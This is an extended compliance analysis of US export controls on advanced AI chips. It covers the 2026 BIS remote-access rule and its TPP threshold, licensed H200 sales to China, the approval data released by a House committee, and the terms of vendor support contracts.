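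BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert. In 2009 hardly anyone rented hundreds of AI chips at a time. After BIS tightened its chip controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. National Law Review attributes this mainly to data centres built to serve Chinese users, and partly to smuggling.

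In May 2025 BIS issued non-binding guidance that made it a red flag if a cloud company could not confirm that its users were headquartered outside China. The binding rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an *interim final rule*, which applies at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

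### What the rule requires

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A company needs a licence to export or re-export an advanced computing chip, or a server containing one, if it knows the chip is going to a data centre that gives "covered companies", as this section calls them, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The same applies to a transfer within a foreign country. Covered companies are those that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. China matters most, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 D:5 countries, including Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua.

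The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. How the tenant uses the chips mostly makes no difference. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s in Milan to answer customers' questions counts the same as one that trains a new model on them. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case. Katten notes that most direct sales to the same companies face a presumption of denial, so BIS treats renting more leniently than selling. One possible reason is that an operator can cut off a tenant's access, but nobody can recall a server already shipped to China.

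The EAR normally do not apply to a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts, known as the *de minimis* level. Under section 744.24, however, a company that assembles servers abroad cannot rely on this rule if it has reason to know, anywhere in the supply chain, that the chips will serve a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

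### Counting to 12 million

An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and TPP multiplies the two:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A covered company can therefore rent 757 H100s without crossing the threshold, but a 758th would bring the total to 12,000,656 TPP. Operators usually rent out whole servers of eight chips. Ninety-four servers stay under the threshold at about 11.9 million TPP, and 95 exceed it at about 12.03 million. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, 95 servers draw a little under one megawatt.

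Newer chips reach the threshold sooner, as these figures from National Law Review show.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most a covered company can rent below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |

Counting is simpler with Nvidia's large cabinets, which hold 72 chips each. It takes five cabinets of the B200 generation to cross the threshold.

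In May 2025 BIS asked vendors to look more closely at data centres that could support more than 10 megawatts of AI servers. That is about 1,000 eight-chip servers, or more than ten times the new threshold of 12 million TPP. The 10-megawatt figure also applied to the whole building, while the new threshold counts only the computing power provided to covered companies. A vendor that still looks closely only at sites above 10 megawatts will miss a two-megawatt site that rents half its chips to one Chinese tenant.

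TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a tenant uses the chips. A tenant with 757 H100s for a year stays below it despite getting about 6.6 million GPU hours, enough to repeat DeepSeek's official V3 run twice, while a tenant with 758 for one day exceeds it with about 18,000 GPU hours.

It is less clear which customers' chips an operator must add together. Katten suggests tracking the computing power allocated to each customer group. WilmerHale describes the count as the access that covered companies, in the plural, receive at a site. If three unrelated Chinese tenants rent 300 chips each, Katten's method gives three totals well under the threshold, while WilmerHale's description gives one total of 900, which is over it. The safer choice for an operator is to use the larger total until BIS says otherwise.

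Splitting the chips between buildings does not lower the count, because BIS adds up the chips in *linked data centres*. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one unit, and a digital link is enough. Four hundred chips in Milan and 400 in Turin count as 800 if one training run can use both. The rule does less about a developer that rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators. The developer would struggle to train one large model across all three, but it could run separate experiments at each.

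### The older rule and its 50 percent test

A vendor also has to check section 744.23, the 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips exported "for an entity" that counts as a covered company. BIS now reads "for" to include chips that the entity buys through somebody else and chips in a data centre where it is the primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power.

This test has no minimum size, so a site can fail one rule and pass the other. In these invented cases, the vendor knows the facts when it sells.

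| Data centre | Chinese tenants | Licence under 744.24? | Licence under 744.23, as BIS reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | One with 760 chips (15%) | Yes | No |
| 100 H100s | One with 60 chips (60%) | No | Yes |
| 1,400 H100s | One with 757 chips (54%) | No | Yes |
| 2,000 H100s | Three, unrelated, with 300 each (45% in all) | Yes, if BIS adds them together | No |

The second case is the easiest to overlook. Sixty chips come to less than a tenth of the new threshold, so a vendor whose software checks only the 12 million figure will let the sale through.

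### Tenants who work for someone else

The operator's direct customer may not be the company that benefits. According to Holland & Knight, BIS extends the rule to a data centre that rents to a customer outside the D:5 countries if that customer trains or helps train models for a D:5 company, or supplies models to it. For example, a Paris consultancy that rents 800 H100s in Milan to build a model for a client in Shenzhen would bring the data centre within the rule, even though no Chinese company has an account there.

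Training for a client is a fairly clear case, but "providing" models covers much more. A French developer with 5,000 chips might have a thousand business customers, one of which belongs to a Chinese group. Nearly every large developer abroad would be affected if that one customer made the whole cluster count, but hardly any would be if only the chips serving that customer counted. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but a vendor supplying such a developer should ask BIS which one applies.

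Ownership arrangements can also hide who a tenant is. National Law Review notes that BIS wants suppliers to look at direct and indirect ownership or control, so that companies cannot avoid the rules through restructurings or spin-offs. Holland & Knight points out that "control" covers more than who the ultimate parent is. If a Chinese group holds 30% of a Singapore start-up's shares and appoints most of its directors, the start-up has no Chinese parent in the ordinary sense, but a vendor should not approve it without further checks.

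### What the supplier must tell, collect and keep

A supplier that ships without a licence must notify the buyer, and Katten adds that the notice must be in writing. According to Jones Day, the notice must state that anyone who uses the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to covered companies will need a licence. It must also tell the buyer to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

The vendor then needs evidence about the data centre's tenants. It does not have to investigate each tenant itself, but BIS expects it to obtain information on the data centre's own customer checks, including whether they cover ownership and control, and to be able to hand this information over. A useful file would hold the operator's screening procedure, a list of tenants with their parent companies' headquarters, and the number of chips each tenant can use. A statement that "all customers undergo KYC"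 would not help much, since it does not show whether anyone asked about parent companies. BIS takes a similar approach to direct sales to China, where its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires buyers to screen remote users.

If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS treats that as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can overcome the presumption only by resolving the red flag before it ships. This reverses the general guidance, under which a vendor could accept a customer's statements until something looked wrong. Holland & Knight describes the new expectation as an affirmative obligation.

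Some operators will have an honest reason to withhold their tenants' names. Their contracts may promise confidentiality, or a tenant may be a bank that does not want its suppliers named. The vendor can accept a list that numbers the tenants instead of naming them, as long as it shows each tenant's ultimate headquarters and chip count and the operator agrees to give BIS the names on request. It is uncertain whether BIS would find such a list sufficient, but it would be far better than a refusal.

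### When the tenants change later

A data centre may have no Chinese tenants when the chips arrive and several a year later. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer within the country, so the change needs a licence even though the chips don't move. WilmerHale notes that the duty to get one falls on whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

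The original vendor's position is less certain. Wiley reads the rule as imposing a continuing duty to monitor, and says a supplier that learns of a changed use may have to notify BIS and obtain authorisation. Other firms say the licence duty falls on the owner or operator, and advise suppliers to consider whether their procedures would detect a change. Under either reading, a vendor that learns of a change cannot treat the old file as current when the operator next orders.

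Operators that were already serving covered companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". If a Chinese tenant uses 60% of a site, an operator that applies for the licence also reveals to BIS that somebody may have broken section 744.23 when the chips were exported. BIS says companies in violation should disclose it voluntarily. Katten sensibly recommends talking to a lawyer first, but the deadline leaves little time for that.

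### Recommender systems

The one notable exception covers *commercial recommender systems*, tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. It does not cover any system that generates text, images, software or other new content, even if the system also makes recommendations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier made.

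Operators will find the word "exclusively" hard to comply with. A shopping company that ranks products during the day and fine-tunes a chatbot on the same chips at night does not qualify. A company that adds machine-written product descriptions to its recommendations probably doesn't either. Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. The text excludes recommender systems, but BIS writes in its introduction that operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. An operator that relies on the exception should get an answer from BIS well before February.

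### Five countries, and American companies inside them

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the tenants are. It also covers transfers within each country, so a Singapore company needs a licence to resell its servers to another company in Singapore. When an exporter makes an exempt sale to an American-headquartered group, it must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month, listing the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Shipments already under way on 19 November could continue without a licence if they arrived within 30 days.

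The exemption is limited because Section 744.24 has no exception for data centres that American companies run. If an American cloud company opens a site in Johor, Malaysia, the vendor can send it 5,000 H100s without a licence and only has to file a monthly report. But if the vendor knows that the site will rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence.

BIS also warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and mentioned import restrictions, new licence requirements and the Entity List as possible consequences. A vendor with a large customer in a sixth country whose chip imports have suddenly jumped should plan for the list of countries to grow.

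### What a support engineer may learn

Section 744.24 regulates chips and their associated software and technology, but not an engineer's time, so a vendor can usually help a data centre without a licence under this section. In doing so, the vendor is likely to learn who uses the chips. An engineer investigating a failed job will often see its owner, its size and the model it is training.

| What the engineer sees | What it may mean |
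|---|---|
| Job logs that name a user at a Hangzhou company | The operator has a covered tenant |
| A schedule that reserves 760 H100s for that tenant | The site is above the threshold |
| One Chinese tenant's jobs filling most of the cluster | The tenant is the primary user under section 744.23 |
| A request to run one training job across two sites | The data centres are linked, and their chips count together |
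| A Paris consultancy's plan to deliver its model to Shenzhen | A covered company has indirect access |
| A text-generating model on a cluster reported as a recommender | The exception does not apply |

Suppose that in March a vendor's engineer answers a ticket from the Milan operator about a job that keeps crashing on 800 H100s. The logs show that the job belongs to a company in Hangzhou. The engineer fixes the fault and closes the ticket. In April the operator orders 64 more servers and states on its form that it has no Chinese tenants. The salesperson has never seen the ticket, but BIS can treat what the engineer learnt as the vendor's knowledge. The vendor needs a licence for the April order unless it can show that the logs were misleading, and it would have trouble explaining why it accepted the form.

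The problem arises sooner with repairs than with new orders. If the operator started renting to the Hangzhou company after the rule took effect, BIS would consider that an unlicensed transfer. An engineer who knows this and keeps servicing the chips risks breaking General Prohibition 10, which bans servicing items involved in a violation. The engineer should report the logs before doing more work, and the vendor should ask the operator for its licence.

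Many support tickets will reveal little about the tenant. A crash report may identify the tenant only by a number, and seeing that does not amount to awareness of a high probability. Vendors need a field on the ticket for any tenant, parent company or chip count the engineer comes across anyway, and someone in compliance to read it before the next shipment. They don't need engineers to search tenants' files, which would breach the operator's trust and probably its contracts.

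The rules on support still apply below the threshold. A Chinese tenant with 700 H100s in Milan does not trigger section 744.24, but a vendor asked to tune that tenant's training code should still ask about military use first.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. It argues that it still regulates chips and has only added a use that requires permission. American export law has long regulated how goods are used abroad. The EAR define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a chip can be "transferred" without moving.

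WilmerHale doubts that this covers the whole rule. It says BIS appears to be using a 2018 statute, which BIS previously applied differently, to regulate a service that foreign companies provide. BIS had also pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access through the cloud, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

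The bill is weaker evidence than it looks, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, if only to avoid lawsuits. BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 is a more serious difficulty, but it addressed a different question, whether a cloud company exports anything to its user. A vendor that ships 5,000 chips to Milan is certainly exporting something, and under section 744.24 the question is what those chips are for. So BIS's position on new sales is probably sound.

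BIS has a weaker legal case when a data centre only changes tenants, because it must then treat signing a rental contract as a transfer of hardware. Its case is weakest for the demand that existing services get a licence by February, since nobody is shipping anything and the use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The threat of "future export restrictions" may explain why BIS was not more careful about this. BIS can refuse an operator its next generation of chips without proving that it may regulate the current rentals, and few operators could risk that.

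BIS's reading of section 744.23 raises a question of fairness as well as legal authority. BIS says the 2023 rule "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable, and National Law Review complains that BIS has made the ban retroactive. The phrase "for an entity" can mean what BIS says it means, since people buy things for others. But in 2024 a vendor's lawyer would have concluded from BIS's published advice that renting was lawful, so punishing a sale from that year would be hard to justify. Punishing a sale made after November 2026 would be easier to justify, because BIS has now told everyone how it reads the rule.

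Courts may not settle these questions soon, because the 2018 statute exempts most BIS decisions from the law companies normally use to sue federal agencies. The first real test may come when somebody contests a penalty. Politics could resolve the questions sooner. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. A vendor should comply with the rule as written and use the comment period to ask for changes.

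### Industry's objections

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence. But if an H100 does at least as much as the H800s that DeepSeek used, a tenant with 757 H100s could repeat the official V3 run in about 153 days instead of DeepSeek's 57, so the threshold would slow such a run without preventing it. The better criticism is that the threshold is fixed while chips improve. It already covers a tenant with 223 B300s, and unless BIS raises it, in a few years it will cover companies that nobody would call frontier developers.

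Vendors also object, as Jensen Huang did at the Senate hearing, that it is hard to know their customers' customers. Under the rule, vendors are now expected to get that information from foreign data centres. An operator knows who its tenants are because it bills them, and it can easily tell the vendor where a tenant's parent company is headquartered. The objection is stronger for the tenants' own clients, since the operator may have no record of them. For those clients, the vendor can reasonably rely on the tenant's written answer until something contradicts it.

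The third complaint is about lost revenue. Commenting on earlier chip controls, the US industry's trade association, SIA (2024), argued that overseas markets account for more than 80% of US semiconductor sales and pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. That share covers every kind of chip, so it overstates the sales that AI controls put at risk. A vendor can also still sell any number of H100s to a data centre in Milan if the tenants are European.

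The argument is stronger for the five countries. The Singapore start-up that wants 512 chips for its own speech model is below the threshold and rents to nobody, yet it must wait for a licence, while an American-owned rival in Singapore only has to appear in a monthly report. BIS justifies the licence requirement by the risk of diversion, which the investigation of Megaspeed makes hard to dismiss. But if licences take months, some honest buyers in South-East Asia will turn to Chinese suppliers, which will not ask about their tenants.

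## Selling to China under licence

Chinese companies can get some American AI chips without going abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips for China and Macau. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, BIS decides each application on its merits if the vendor certifies a list of facts about the chips, the buyer and the American market. Otherwise, it still presumes refusal.

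A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 qualifies easily, AMD's MI325X qualifies by only 81 TPP, and Nvidia's newer B200 is far over the limit.

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence if a vendor ships the same chip to China from a third country, or sells it to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Since manufacturers assemble the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first. The government then charges a 25% tariff on them to collect the share of sales that President Trump demanded when he allowed the sales in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Constitution forbids export taxes and a statute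 forbids BIS to collect fees for licences, so a direct charge would have been legally awkward.

### What the vendor certifies

| Subject | What the vendor must certify or supply | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | Its specifications, and a test of every shipment by an independent US laboratory, which may use samples | The laboratory |
| Volume | Proof that exports to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the computing power that the same product has supplied to US customers | BIS, from sales records |
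| American supply | That the exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US users | BIS, but only in part |
| End use | That the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes, and that no Entity List company is a party | BIS can check names, but hardly the use |
| Customer checks | The buyer's own description of its KYC procedures | BIS can read the description |
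| Remote users | A list of intended renters in, or with parents in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela | Mostly the buyer |
| Models | If the buyer rents out computing power, limits on who receives models trained on the chips | Mostly the buyer |
| Security | A description of the buyer's physical security | Anyone allowed to visit |

A vendor can apply first and promise to file the certificates later, but BIS must have them before the chips leave the country.

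The volume limit is cumulative, so if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by the date of its application, it could export up to 500,000 to China. The supply certificate is much harder to prove, because the vendor has to say what a factory would otherwise have made. Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported that, on the day the rule took effect, Moolenaar called the shortage of memory chips an "immediate challenge" to the new conditions.

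The end-use certificate goes further than section 744.6, the rule on support by U.S. persons, because it also covers ordinary armies. A *military end user* under the EAR can be any branch of the armed services, the national police, or a company whose work is meant to support military uses. An engineer may be free to help a laboratory whose model an army hospital uses for patient records, but the certificate bars an H200 buyer from giving that hospital remote access to the chips.

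A buyer that rents out computing power may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a big cloud business, from publishing such a model for anyone to download. BIS does not require the same promise from laboratories that buy H200s purely for their own use, although their published models raise the same concern. Chinese military units could have obtained DeepSeek's models by downloading them.

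BIS does not appear to have changed these conditions since January. *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (Goel, 2026) reports that Commerce still cited the January rule as the basis for its H200 approvals when it defended them in November.

### Support after the sale

BIS left the question of technical support largely unresolved. Its new policy covers *commodities*, a term that excludes software and technology in the EAR. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) lists the related software and technology among the items that remain controlled, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications outside the new policy. An H200 licence therefore doesn't allow Nvidia's engineers to explain unpublished chip designs to the buyer.

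None of the certificates deals with engineering support. A vendor that wants to tune a licensed buyer's training code must take the same steps as for any other Chinese developer. The EAR have long included an exception for the minimum technology that a customer needs to install, run and repair a lawfully exported product. A vendor should confirm that the exception covers these chips before relying on it. A replacement H200 is another export and needs its own authorisation.

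The licence makes support somewhat safer, because the chips are in China lawfully and the vendor has a list of the expected remote users. If an engineer finds an unlisted tenant in the job logs, the vendor has reason to think that a certificate is wrong. A sensible vendor would describe the planned support in the licence application, so that BIS can approve it or object before the chips leave.

### What BIS approved, and what arrived

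On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, released licensing data that the law normally keeps confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that vendors had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). That article and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) also list individual approvals.

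| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

Together they total about 597,000 chips. BIS probably capped each vendor's sales to each buyer at 75,000, since that figure recurs so often. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba had sought about 950,000. Even 75,000 H200s is more than 36 times the number of H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. If AMD's 300,000 were all MI325Xs, AMD could deliver them only after shipping at least 600,000 to American customers.

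Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD received approvals for 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says aid China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The criticism is weaker for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD because the Pentagon listed them in February 2026, withdrew that list, and named them again in June, after the approvals. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself block a chip licence, but a vendor about to certify that Tencent is not a military end user should be able to explain why it disagrees with the Pentagon.

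The committee's tables, dated 11 May, list the sales as "Approved, not shipped". In February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that shipments had begun by July, but that Kessler, the head of BIS, described them as "very few". This was partly because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and approved few purchases.

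Deliveries then rose. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2% of its data centre revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without giving a reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's reported revenue looks too low for that many sales. Licensed sales in the previous quarter were under 1% of data centre revenue, so the two quarters together probably brought in less than $3.5 billion. That is under $6,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

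### The companies that reporters questioned

Some of the most doubtful companies named in the licences are installers, which assemble chips into servers for others. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) describes visits by New York Times reporters to two of them. New Matrix, a Beijing firm founded 17 months earlier, gave an address that was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the building's managers had no record of the firm. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List. The office of Maginfra, the other installer, was a small locked room with a few desks. Maginfra shares staff and patents with Inspur, which is also on the Entity List.

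The Times also traced Yindun Cloud and Shanghai Jiatang, two firms licensed to buy H200s, to groups that have supplied China's military or its contractors. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that Nvidia applied in April to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a company with ties to Megaspeed.

These ties come close to several of the red flags on BIS's lists, though they don't prove that anyone diverted a chip. The January certificates also leave a gap, because a vendor must describe the physical security of the final recipient but not of the installer that handles the chips first.

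The committee found that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Because the rating was always the same, it cannot help officials decide which applications to examine more closely.

Nvidia answered that its shipments were legal and authorised by the government. It said the review took more than half a year and came with strict conditions, and that it had never shipped an H200 to the Megaspeed-linked company and would not. Commerce said that several agencies decide on licences together and that its rule puts heavy security requirements on applicants. HK01's *《紐時》：多間獲批購買英偉達晶片中國企業疑為空殼公司* reports that BIS said it examines every application for national security risks. Nvidia thus relies on the government's review, which relies partly on Nvidia's own certifications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites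 three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, which would further weaken the government's review. A vendor shouldn't treat an approval as proof that someone else has visited the buyer's address.

### Whether a vendor can certify civilian use

Moolenaar concludes from China's policy of military-civil fusion that no vendor can truthfully certify civilian use. Other opponents of the sales focus on the chip itself. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reported that two senior Democrats quoted the Justice Department's description of such chips as "integral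 to modern military applications".

Moolenaar's claim reads too much into the certificate. The vendor confirms that the chips "are not for" a military end use, which describes their purpose. If DiDi, a ride-hailing company, buys chips to match drivers with passengers, that is their purpose, even if the army might one day ask for them. If national policy alone made every certificate false, BIS could never have approved a sale under its own rule.

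For cloud companies, Moolenaar is close to right. A buyer that rents out computing power must keep every military end user away from the chips, and must not give any of them access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips. If such a company trains a chatbot on licensed H200s and opens it to the public, some users will work for the army or the national police, and the company has no practical way to find them all. A vendor can honestly pass on the company's promise to try to exclude them, but it can hardly believe that the company will always succeed. The vendor would take less risk by certifying a separate cluster for one stated purpose, such as ranking videos.

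BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certificates by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It has long depended on the Chinese government's cooperation to visit buyers in China. Company registers and street addresses are easier to check, as the reporters showed. Finding out which jobs run on the chips would require the buyer's logs, which the buyer could edit.

The annual report that BIS must send Congress on export licensing probably leaves out the approved H200 sales. It covers licence applications and site checks that involve companies on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress*, and a vendor cannot certify an H200 sale to such a company. This gap is one reason the committee had to release the data itself.

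### The case for licensed sales

According to a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, Kessler argues that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" will strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was blunter when he defended sales of a weaker chip in July 2025, saying he hoped Chinese companies would "get addicted" to American technology (Qian 2025, *US Clears Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Exports to China*).

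Licensed sales have the advantage of coming with conditions. The buyer has to name its remote users and describe its security, which smugglers do not do, and the US government has no say over how Chinese companies use Huawei's chips. But BIS can enforce the conditions only by threatening to withhold the next shipment, which works only while the buyer wants more chips.

The attempt to make China dependent on American chips went poorly in its first year, because Beijing understood Lutnick's aim and limited the purchases. Creating dependence without the military risk is also hard. In a letter opposing the sales, Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that China was so short of advanced chips that the government was rationing factory capacity in Huawei's favour. Nvidia says that China's military has millions of domestic chips to spare. If the committee is right, Chinese developers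 would come to depend on the H200, and the extra computing power would matter to the armed forces too. If Nvidia is right, neither effect would be large. Someone who defends the sales because they create dependence therefore can't also dismiss the military risk by saying that China has plenty of chips.

### When a certificate is wrong in good faith

A vendor can check a buyer carefully, sign an honest certificate and still be wrong. BIS can generally impose civil penalties without proving intent, while a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. Good faith therefore reduces the vendor's exposure but does not remove it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the certificates among the new risks of selling. How much good faith helps depends on what the vendor could have found out. A vendor has a better excuse for missing a military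 customer hidden in a tenant's records than for missing that an installer's office is empty.

Under the EAR, a certificate counts as a continuing statement, so the vendor must tell BIS if a material fact changes. Suppose a vendor has a licence to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, and six months later an engineer finds a provincial police force among the tenants. The vendor should report it, hold any undelivered chips, and stop servicing the cluster until BIS answers. BIS can revoke the licence or put the buyer on the Entity List, but it cannot get the delivered chips back.

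Delivering the chips in stages would limit the damage. If the vendor ships an order of 10,000 chips in batches of 1,000 and checks the tenants against the licence before each batch, a problem found after the second batch leaves 2,000 chips in the wrong hands instead of 10,000. The buyer also has a reason to answer questions until the last batch arrives.

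## Writing the agreement with a supported developer

BIS approves some sales in advance, but no regulator approves an engineer's ordinary help with training code, so the contract has to set most of what the vendor and the developer owe each other. Often the two sides never negotiate one. The developer clicks to accept the vendor's standard terms, and months later one of the vendor's engineers is working on the developer's training code under terms written for people who download software.

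### What the public terms promise

NVIDIA and AMD both publish terms that a developer can read before it asks for help. NVIDIA's main software licence (NVIDIA, 2026) covers free tools and paid products such as AI Enterprise, whose subscribers get support. NVIDIA has separate terms for its developer websites and for the community level of the NVIDIA Partner Network, which is open to companies that build systems around its products. AMD publishes terms for its Developer Cloud, where developers use AMD's chips over a network.

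| Terms | Most the vendor will normally pay | Who must keep secrets | How the vendor can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA software licence | Twelve months' fees for a paid product; $100 for free software | Both sides, for five years | With written notice, for a breach or to comply with the law |
| NVIDIA developer websites | $50 | The developer only | At any time |
| NVIDIA Partner Network | $10,000 | The partner only, for three years | At any time, with or without a reason |
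| AMD Developer Cloud | $100 | Nobody; the terms have no such clause | At once for a violation or "potential violation"; otherwise by written notice |

Only the software licence obliges the vendor to keep a developer's secrets. In it, Nvidia also promises that its paid products contain no malicious code that it knows of, and that they will broadly match their documentation for 30 days. The support described in the licence consists of patches, corrections and general updates, and any further enhancement falls outside the agreement. Nvidia also states that its advice never widens the warranties, so an engineer's assurance that a rewritten kernel is safe to use adds nothing to them.

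AMD does not warrant that what users upload to its cloud will be secure, and it may delete their data once the arrangement ends. Members of AMD's AI Developer Program can reach its engineers through monthly office hours and a private Discord channel. A start-up that pastes its training code into such a channel may be showing it to other members. Nvidia avoids this problem on its developer websites by telling users not to upload confidential information unless a separate product agreement allows it.

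The liability caps matter when the vendor's help causes a loss. Suppose a start-up pays $100,000 a year for Nvidia's software and trains on 512 rented chips at $2 per GPU hour, and a faulty patch ruins three weeks of work.

512 × 24 × 21 × $2 ≈ $516,000

Under the licence, the start-up could recover at most $100,000. It might recover nothing, because the parties exclude claims for lost use and lost data. If the patch were part of a free library, the cap would be $100.

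Limits like these are reasonable for a vendor that gives the same library to millions of people and cannot see how they use it. They are hard to defend once one of the vendor's engineers has spent a month working in one customer's code, because the vendor then knows what damage a mistake would do and has chosen to take on the work.

### What the vendor owes the developer

A support agreement should begin by stating which fault or bottleneck the vendor's engineer will work on, for how many hours, and what counts as finished. The vendor shouldn't promise a particular speed, because the share of a chip's peak that a training run reaches depends on the developer's code as much as on the vendor's. It can promise to measure the run before and after the engineer's work. The developer will also want permission to show those measurements to its investors and cloud provider, since Nvidia's licence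 restricts what customers may disclose about its software's performance.

The agreement needs to protect confidentiality more carefully than the standard wording does. Nvidia treats a customer's suggestions, fixes and techniques for its software as *feedback*, which it may use and sell for any purpose, even if the customer marked them confidential, as long as it does not name the customer. In a joint debugging session, a laboratory's best method for moving data between chips could easily count as a technique for Nvidia's software. The simplest fix is to state in the agreement that nothing is feedback unless the developer submits it in writing as feedback.

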